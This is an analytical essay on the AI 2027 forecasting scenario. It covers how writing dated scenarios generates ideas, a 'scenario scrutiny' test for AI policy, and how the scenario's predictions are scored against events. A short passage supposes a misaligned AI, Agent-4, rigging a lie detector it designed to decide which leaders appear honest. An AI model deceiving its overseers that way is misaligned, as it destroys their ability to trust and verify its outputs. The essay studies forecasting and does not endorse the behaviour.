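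A second idea came from a scenario he wrote privately while working at OpenAI. If one company starts to pull ahead by automating its research, the companies a few months behind gain a reason to call for safety rules and transparency, which they may have opposed while they thought they could win.

The third came from a war game in which a player suggested using very capable AIs to build lie detectors that worked. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this "changed everything" in the game. Two governments could test each other's leaders every day, asking whether they knew of any treaty violation, which made possible a treaty that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

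These ideas were new to the people who had them, but that doesn't make them true. Events have tested only the first at any length. Companies did start with chatbots that denied having feelings and later moved away from that answer, but the rest of the prediction hasn't come true. In 2023 Kokotajlo decided he had missed an important inference, that a handful of large companies would control the best models and face too little competition to have to give users what they wanted. He told Asterisk in 2026 that the idea was partly right and partly wrong.

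The second idea is plausible without a scenario. Economists have long known that a firm may favour regulation that costs its rivals more than it costs itself. Writing the story brought this to mind at a useful moment, but someone could also have thought of it by asking what each company wants.

The lie detector is the most original of the three and the least supported. The players assumed that superhuman AIs could probably build one. Even if they could, both governments would have to trust a device designed by an AI. In the autumn of AI 2027, the system best able to design it is Agent-4, which is misaligned. If a treaty relied on its lie detector, Agent-4 could decide which leaders appeared honest.

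The same method also produced vivid but wrong ideas. In the 2021 essay, the internet splits by 2026 into four territories with separate software, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he had basically been wrong about this. He had also expected AI assistants to become companions that play video games with their users, overlooking that processing video costs a lot and brings in little extra revenue. Writing the scenario didn't force him to compare the two. Judging the method by its ideas means counting these errors along with the successes.

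### The ending they couldn't write

Kokotajlo goes further, claiming that writing out a possibility can show it to be more or less plausible than the writer thought. He told Asterisk that sometimes every step turns out to make sense, and sometimes "You can't fix the plot holes."

The best example of a plot hole comes from the longer slowdown that the team tried to write but couldn't make politically believable. Lifland told AXRP that this was worth knowing. The team had learned that if alignment takes a long time, a good outcome depends on political conditions they couldn't describe. A forecaster who gave success a 30% chance might never have discovered this.

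Failing to write a consistent story of a long slowdown is weak evidence that one is impossible, because writers fail for many reasons. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying that he didn't know how to write a consistent path to an intelligence explosion except for "a ridiculously fast takeoff". Few people would conclude from this that slower takeoffs are unlikely. A slow takeoff involves more years, more actors and more reactions, so it is harder to write whether or not it is likely.

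The AI Futures Project did later write a long slowdown, in AI 2040, where it could recommend the politics instead of predicting them.

### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025, while working on that story, the AI Futures Project turned the lesson into a test for other people's policy proposals. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who recommends a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The post describes six weaknesses in proposals that this can reveal.

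| Weakness | The project's example | What the writer discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values that nobody opposes | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | There may be no actual plan |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation | AGI can do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with the lead |
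| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Countries will look for ways out of it |
| Inconsistencies | A pause agreed before the superhuman coder | The means of checking compliance don't exist yet |
| Missing what's important | Making AI companies legally liable for harm | Liability doesn't help a company that must choose between a misaligned AI and losing its lead |

In the fifth example, the authors wanted the United States and China in their story to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote the scene, they saw that neither side could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology hadn't been invented. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, to an earlier part of the story. They report that this also changed what they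 recommend governments do now.

The invented payoffs from the discussion of self-fulfilling forecasts show why checking matters so much. A government values a mutual slowdown at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 3, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. Suppose that it has signed a pause and thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will cheat. Keeping its word is worth 5 on average, and breaking it is worth 5.5, so it breaks the pause. Now suppose that inspectors catch four out of five cheats early enough for the government to join the race without having lost anything. Keeping its word is then worth

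0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2,

and it keeps the pause. Inspectors raise the chance of cheating that the government will tolerate from 40% to about 77%.

The other weaknesses apply to the pause as well. A writer who asks what comes next must say what researchers do during the pause and what would end it. One question raised in the post is what happens if AI takes longer than expected and China learns to make all its own chips. Inspectors who had relied on counting imported chips would then have far fewer to count.

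The AI Futures Project learned the order of events by writing the story. A verification programme has to start years before a pause, which is easy to miss in a list of good policies that includes both, but obvious to a writer who has to date each event. The story wasn't needed to identify verification as a problem, which arms-control negotiators have worried about for decades, or to do the calculation above.

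### How much the test proves

The project compares its standard to requiring a blueprint from firms that bid for a building contract. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a firm without one shouldn't be considered. This is a sensible rule for plans that claim to solve the whole problem. It works less well for proposals that would make a modest difference, as the post acknowledges. For those, the post suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters and asking how much the writer had to change the most likely story to reach that scenario.

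The result also depends on which story the writer starts from. Liability law looks useless in the autumn of AI 2027, when OpenBrain has weeks to decide about Agent-4. In a slower future, where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts would have time to make companies pay for the harm, and liability might be one of the better policies. The authors concede this about misuse, but reply that many people who suggest liability are worried about a race and misalignment.

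A commenter on the post objected to the idea of equilibrium because leaders such as Trump act on ego or whim, and a public insult from Xi could shift American policy without changing either country's interests. A footnote partly anticipates this by allowing that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, if the writer explains why. The objection still has force, because a writer can always find a reason for any move that suits the plot.

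When one person writes every part, the main weakness of testing a policy by writing a story in which it works is that the result depends partly on the writer's ability. A skilled writer can produce a convincing story in which a bad policy works, and an unimaginative one may fail to write a story for a good policy. War games suggest a remedy, since each player pursues one actor's interests and has no reason to protect the plan. A proposal would face a harder test if its author wrote what the government does and an opponent wrote how China and the companies respond.

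Others test policies against several futures at once. The forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this as a complement to forecasting, since neither expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five stories and deliberately leaves out any new British policy, so that officials can add one and see what changes. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this exercise, which explores the possibilities, from scrutiny, which strengthens one plan. But its post also says that a good policy should work in many plausible worlds, which a writer can't establish from one story.

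### What the dates contribute

A novel or an undated war game can also suggest ideas, and the idea of the lie detector came from a game. Kokotajlo distrusts fiction as a source of lessons because most authors want to entertain or to prove a point, and many choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it. He tries to write events in the order they happen. A careful novelist could do that too, so the difference is more in the writer's aim than in the use of dates.

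Adding dates to a story has three benefits. Dates show when one event has to start before another. They also require the writer to say how long things take, which is often where people disagree. In 2021 Kokotajlo praised the AI researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster as helpful but regretted that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. Finally, dates let two people compare their expectations. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that two people who write dated scenarios may find that they agree about the next three years and then diverge, because one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. Without dates, two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may never find out that they mean different things.

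None of this requires monthly dates, and dates don't answer questions that a writer skips. Kokotajlo was disappointed by an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a year for each advance but said little about how anyone would make the AIs safe or who would control them. Kokotajlo has asked optimists to write a scenario at least a tenth as detailed as AI 2027, and he thinks his own team's slowdown ending is the most detailed hopeful account there is.

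### The branches a story leaves out

The writer of a single story picks one option at each step, and the reader doesn't see how likely the others were. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in its post on scrutiny, where it says it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". It recommends boxes and notes, like those in AI 2027, to mark which claims are firm.

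Marcus, who called AI 2027 "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis of a range of scenarios, wanted a decision tree. But a full tree with ten successive yes-or-no choices would have 1,024 endings and need 1,023 probabilities, one for every choice on every route. AI 2027 could instead have kept its single story and put a probability beside each of its ten main choices. A reader who learned that the authors gave Agent-4's particular goals a 10% or 20% chance would see that they expected it to have other goals.

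At a two-day workshop in 2023, Metaculus brought its professional forecasters together with specialists to assess policies through scenarios. They gave a low probability to meaningful American AI policy before 2027, and a higher one if an AI incident happened first. Comparing the two probabilities shows how much the forecast depends on an incident. AI 2027 doesn't provide such a comparison for any of its turning points.

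Lifland had tried a similar combination a year before AI 2027 appeared. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), which he wrote with other organisers, participants each wrote a story in five stages from the present to superintelligence, then read one another's stories in groups of three. For each story, they estimated when superintelligence would arrive and how likely humanity would be to lose power, assuming the story had come true up to a given stage. The two forecasters who agree on 20% would give different answers to these questions as soon as a capable AI appeared in the story.

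Nearly all the 23 people who completed the feedback survey thought the day had been worthwhile. When Romeo Dean and a colleague repeated the exercise with a student group, they replaced the probability questions with forecasts of seven AI test scores. They thought it went better, though they decided afterwards that three scores would have been enough. This is only the organisers' impression, but it suggests that estimating probabilities for someone else's story is tiring, which may partly explain why published scenarios rarely include probabilities.

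Trees can also miss things, because someone has to think of a branch before giving it a probability. A tree of treaty negotiations drawn in 2024 would probably have left out lie detectors. Writing a story or playing a game helps people find branches, and drawing a tree makes them state how much each one matters. The authors' strongest claim, that a bare probability hides assumptions, supports both approaches. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed all ten of their assumptions without writing a story.

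### Learning and predicting

The introduction to AI Futures Project's scenario gives learning as one reason for writing it, since "Painting the whole picture makes us notice important questions". During the writing, that aim fits well with the stated goal of predictive accuracy, because a writer who stops asking what would really happen can make the plot do anything and will learn little from it.

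A team that wants to learn the most from a scenario should write about the futures it has thought about least, even though the future it already considers most likely is the better choice for accuracy. The slowdown ending taught the authors something because they thought it less likely than the race ending.

The writers of a scenario do most of the learning. Participants in Lifland's workshop generally found writing their own scenario more valuable than discussing it, and someone who reads AI 2027 gets the finished path without the discarded drafts and war games. Readers benefit when they use the story to find out where they disagree, but many will simply find it more convincing than a number.

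The writers can't be sure of what they learned either, because a possibility may seem more plausible after months of work only because it has become easier to imagine. The post on scrutiny mentions this effect and calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. A team could check for this by recording its probabilities first, writing a rival scenario with equal care, and seeing whether its estimates still moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project hasn't published such a comparison.

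### What other people built on it

Much of the case for a concrete story is that others can respond to it. Alexander said the team wanted enough detail for people to object and "write their own thing". That worked on at least one blogger, who begins *My AI Predictions for 2027* with Alexander's remark and explains that gloating at Christmas 2027 won't count without a prediction on the record.

Lifland was disappointed by more than the alternative scenarios that people sent in. He told AXRP that little high-quality work of any kind had built on AI 2027, although some people had written thoughtfully about it. But he thinks that newcomers to AI safety who arrive through the scenario understand the danger more clearly than those who come by other routes.

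The errors that titotal and Peter Johnson helped find were in the timelines model and would have been found without any story. Harms's month-by-month commentary is better evidence that the story itself was useful, because going through the plot made him state his expectations about Taiwan precisely enough for Greenblatt to challenge one of them. Larsen published a list of suggestions for further work on AI 2040 in July 2026, the day after it appeared.

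## How to score a detailed scenario against events

The AI Futures Project wrote in the introduction to AI 2027 that its predictions, together with rival ones from critics, would "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Forecasters have a standard way to score predictions of single events, but it requires probabilities, and a scenario contains very few.

### Scores for probabilities

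The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The grader subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and squares the difference, so lower scores are better. Suppose the event happens:

A forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

A forecaster who gave it 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list on a forum, includes Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time.

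The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.30 by calling it impossible and 0.70 by calling it certain. Counting the correct sentences in a story doesn't have this property, because a writer can raise the count by adding safe sentences.

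AI 2027 disclaims certainty, so grading every sentence as a 100% claim would penalise it unfairly, but grading every sentence as a mere possibility would make it impossible to penalise. The supplements contain some probabilities that can be scored. With Lifland's values, the simpler method in the timelines forecast gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and about 30% after the corrections. If nobody has built one by then, those figures will get Brier scores of 0.30 and 0.09, where lower is better. If somebody has, they will get 0.20 and 0.49. A single event is too little evidence to show which version was better.

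A forecast of a date should be scored so that a near miss does better than a wide one. The ranked probability score does this. For each year, the grader takes the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by the end of that year, subtracts the outcome (1 if it has happened, 0 if not) and squares the result, then adds up the squares. The table shows the calculation for 2026 to 2030 for the invented forecaster from the earlier table and for a person who flatly asserts that the superhuman coder will arrive in 2027.

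| First superhuman coder arrives | Invented forecaster | Flat claim of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0.80 | 1 |
| After 2030 | 0.88 | 4 |

The flat claim scores best if it is exactly right, slightly worse than the invented forecaster if it is off by a year, and very badly if it is off by several years. Grading the story's date as though the authors had been certain of it means using the right-hand column, but their published distributions belong in the middle one.

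### What counts as a prediction

When a scenario gives no probabilities, a grader must first decide which sentences to grade. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reviewer listed everything that could reasonably pass for a prediction in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 chapters of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, from the size of the largest training run to "The hype is building". The reviewer then asked an AI model, o3-mini, to make its own list, and accepted 23 of the 29 predictions it produced. The model also found two predictions that the reviewer had missed, in one of which Kokotajlo had used the word "predict".

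The reviewer gave each prediction 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant the claim was already common knowledge, and 5 meant no trend pointed to it. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The totals below correct an addition error that a commenter noticed.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
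| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% to 50% to 44% as Kokotajlo's essay moved further from 2021. The reviewer was most impressed by three claims: that revenue would repay training costs within a year or so, that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kokotajlo wrongly expected the hype to fade in 2024 and new factories to end the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Technical claims generally did better than claims about society.

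These results are good but limited in two ways. The reviewer changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who hadn't checked or endorsed all of them. The reviewer also assigned the difficulty points in 2025, judging how surprising each claim was in 2021 while already knowing what had happened.

Thane (2025) raised the same problem in a forum comment. He thought AI 2027 was close to the default view in well-informed circles, and he asked whether an equally well-informed reader in 2021 would have found the earlier essay just as ordinary. If so, the credit for the essay's record belongs to a whole group of people and only partly to its author. The reviewer compared Kokotajlo only with Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness against Kokotajlo's 1.43. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and the reviewer called the comparison somewhat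 unfair.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in the 2026 interview with Asterisk. He thought he had foreseen each step from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then to agents. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He had underestimated the spread of chatbots, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 when there were already billions.

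### The right event at the wrong time

Kokotajlo's prediction about the board game Diplomacy shows how much a grade depends on wording. He wrote that AIs would master the game in 2025 as part of the training that turned chatbots into agents. An AI called Cicero played it well in 2022, though Kokotajlo told Asterisk that it might have lost if its opponents had known they were playing a machine. Agents arrived roughly on time in 2025, but companies had trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. A grader could mark the passage as a hit on agents, an early hit on Diplomacy, or a miss on the causal story connecting them. The miss is the most serious for a forecaster who builds each year on the one before, because a wrong cause can lead to errors in later years.

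Some claims cannot be graded. Most reviewers count the predicted flood of AI propaganda as a miss. Kokotajlo mostly agrees, but he thinks the effect may be as large as he predicted and that nobody outside the bot farms can measure it.

One disputed near miss in AI 2027 is its forecast that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real software bugs. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September and calls that remarkably close. A commenter on the forum where it appeared replied that a month or two is a long delay on a four-month forecast. The AI 2027 team judged progress on the test surprisingly slow, because they counted a best score of 74.5% at the deadline, up from a starting point of 72%. The 74.5% was Claude Opus 4.1's score, which *Checking in on AI-2027* lists as 80%, probably because companies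 often publish a second score for runs that use extra computing power. OpenAI has since stopped recommending the test, partly because models had seen some of its problems during training. A forecast about a test score therefore needs to specify the test, the conditions and the day, and the test has to stay meaningful until that day.

### How the authors compute the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measures speed instead of marking each prediction a hit or a miss. For each quantity, it estimates the pace of real events as a percentage of their pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. Companies in the scenario reach $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six, so its pace was roughly a third of the scenario's.

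They graded 15 quantities this way, sorted them into categories such as computing power and revenue, and averaged the categories. The results fell between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 quantities directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and most of their uncertainty is about what AIs can do with a given amount of it. That reason is sensible, and it counts in their favour that the choice lowered their own grade. Even so, the choice of averaging method changed the result by almost 20 points.

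The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. AI was speeding up software research much less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start. They gave two results for METR's time horizons because the graph they originally published contained an error. Actual progress was 104% as fast as a central trajectory from their April 2025 model and 66% as fast as the faulty curve. The authors couldn't say with any confidence whether a company had secretly trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5, so the grade for the largest training run is partly a guess.

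The AI 2027 forecasters judged most of their qualitative claims to be on pace. As predicted, agents appeared in mid-2025 but bungled tasks and struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly among professionals. The leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario, up to two months apart instead of three to nine. The forecasters were unsure about their claim that no AI would misbehave as badly in public as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, but users had partly provoked it, and a footnote in AI 2027 excludes provoked incidents. Grading such cases takes a lot of judgment, and here the forecasters were grading their own predictions. They also admitted that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

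A reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) pointed out that claims about alignment cannot be graded this way at all. Nobody can yet measure whether a model shares its makers' goals the way anyone can look up revenue, and both of the scenario's endings depend on whether it does.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because they dropped the forecasts for mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss, and for computing power in late 2025. Replacing old measurements with current ones is reasonable for estimating today's speed, but the August range and February's 65% cover different sets of claims.

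The August grading also found clear misses. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to one giant site. The authors thought they would have heard if anything like that had happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain by then protects its models against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, while in the authors' view Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents. Their worst numerical error was about public opinion, where the survey they had chosen showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI. Their forecast that China would be six months behind the leading American company was close to the latest estimate of about seven.

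### Turning the pace into a date

The authors convert the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 appeared in early April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal, and they place the full automation of coding at the start of 2027. The new date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years become 2.33, which gives August 2027. The table shows the same calculation for the various pace figures, both for this date and for the end of 2027, when the story reaches superintelligence.

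| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's figure, August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 quantities, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

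The formula assumes one speed for the whole story. Most of the evidence for that speed comes from 2025 and early 2026, before AI was doing much AI research, but the story's 2027 events depend on AI doing most of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo made one such correction in February. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and their separate timelines model then placed the period between automated coding and superintelligence in mid-2028–mid-2030 instead of late 2027–mid-2029.

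Kokotajlo gave the result little weight in August. His other three methods for dating automated coding agreed with one another, and the stretched calendar moved his forecast one month earlier. He found the agreement somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. In a footnote to the same update, Lifland and colleagues concede that they may still have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

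### A worked example: revenue in 2026

The side panel labels OpenBrain's $35 billion revenue "2026 annual". Annual revenue is what a company takes in over twelve months, but news reports usually give the run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve or the latest quarter's multiplied by four. For a fast-growing company, the December run rate is much higher than the revenue for the year.

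Lifland and Kokotajlo put the run rate of the scenario's leading company at $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. If it grows at a constant percentage rate in between, its revenue for the year is

(55 − 18) / ln(55/18) = $33 billion,

which is close to the panel's figure. A real company that followed the scenario exactly would therefore finish 2026 with a run rate of $55 billion. Anyone who compared that with the panel's $35 billion would wrongly conclude that it was 57% ahead.

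Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. That is a run rate of $67 billion, which can't be compared directly with the panel. The scenario's curve implies about $9 billion for the same quarter, so Anthropic earned nearly twice as much. Its annual revenue will probably exceed the scenario's too. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the second half of the year will be $33.6 billion, and Anthropic was already earning more than $1 billion a month in February.

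The authors compared OpenBrain with OpenAI in February, so a grader who now switches to Anthropic because its figures are higher biases the score somewhat in the scenario's favor. Even a fair comparison shows only that customers spent more than the scenario predicted, which is weak evidence about whether AIs are approaching Agent-3's abilities.

### Grades from other people

The forecasters produced the pace figures themselves. They published a spreadsheet of their estimates, which lets readers check them, but seeing whether outsiders reach similar conclusions is a more independent test.

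*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), published in July, was among the earliest assessments of the scenario. It found that agents were behind schedule, but by then only about 13% of the scenario's timeline to self-improving AI had elapsed. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), published the following April, covers 53 predictions.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
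| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

By this count, 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. If the grader leaves out the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable, the share is 87%. Neither percentage measures skill, because the tracker weights easy and hard predictions equally, and "on track" is itself a forecast.

Naam, who relies on data from real work inside the companies, is much less favourable. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 implies. The authors' figure of 104% came from METR's test tasks, which have clear right answers. Both results can be correct because they measure different kinds of work, but the scenario's plot depends on the messier kind that Naam examines.

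A prediction market can supply some of the missing probabilities. A copy of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, where people bet play money, shows 70% for the revenue claim, 62% for a change in the mainstream view of AI, 48% for AIs that can do everything a computer science degree teaches, 28% for a public model of a certain size by the end of 2025 and 9% for China nationalising AI research. These add up to about 2.2, so the traders expected roughly two of the five claims to come true. If four did, the scenario would deserve much more credit than a raw count suggests. However, the market's revenue figure is $45 billion and the panel's is $35 billion, so a reliable score also requires an accurate record of the original claim.

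The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly survey of the field, scores its predictions by fixed rules. Its writers give each prediction a threshold and a deadline of about a year, never edit the wording afterwards, and publish a reason for every verdict. They grade themselves, and recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the ten forecasts they made in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also gives probabilities. It names an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gives AIs about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is 0.16, so ten predictions are enough for a real test. AI 2027 could have given probabilities for ten of its own claims in the same way.

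### Rival forecasts

If events move at 75% of the pace a scenario predicted, the scenario may still be more accurate than the alternatives. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. By that comparison, AI 2027 made the less common error of predicting progress that was too fast.

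The results for 2025 alone are more mixed. A survey for that year predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, above the actual 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* likewise describes forecasters as having overshot. Like the survey, AI 2027 predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred, but its revenue forecast was far closer.

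Few critics of the scenario have made dated predictions of their own. Marcus did so for 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. This forecast is easy to grade because it names a number, a list of tasks and a date. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Both predictions are bold because they contradict the scenario directly, but honest graders could disagree about what counts as "scary" or "meaningfully". If AI speeds up research by half without replacing any researchers, for example, both sides could say they were right about self-improvement.

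### What a correct beginning is worth

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much less grounded after 2026, so a good grade for 2025 and 2026 covers only the easier part.

How much a scenario's early accuracy supports its later chapters depends on what other views predicted for the same early period. Suppose a reader gives the scenario's account of 2027 a 20% chance of being broadly right, and thinks that if it is right, the early chapters had an 80% chance of coming out about as well as they did. If that chance would have been 60% with the account wrong, the good start raises the 20% to only 25%. If it would have been 10%, the good start raises the 20% to 67%.

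Most of the 2025 claims are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because people who expected none also expected better agents, larger datacentres and higher test scores. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and the company Mechanize, which expects general AI to take longer, disagree mainly about what test scores mean for real work, and less about how fast they will rise. A correct forecast of the scores therefore doesn't show which of them is right. The revenue forecast is somewhat better evidence, because most forecasters got revenue wrong, but it bears on demand for AI and reveals little about automated research.

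Kokotajlo takes a similar view of his earlier success. When Asterisk asked how much the 2021 essay's record should make people trust AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said AI 2027 looked fewer years ahead but covered more technological change, including entirely new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion.

The most useful early claim to score is that AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, because slower forecasts disagree with it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this measure to be well behind the scenario's pace. The group's estimate of a 1.7 times speed-up, derived from METR's visit to Anthropic in November, would put it almost on schedule, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing and the public can't see all the evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also guessed in February that even at the end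 of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.
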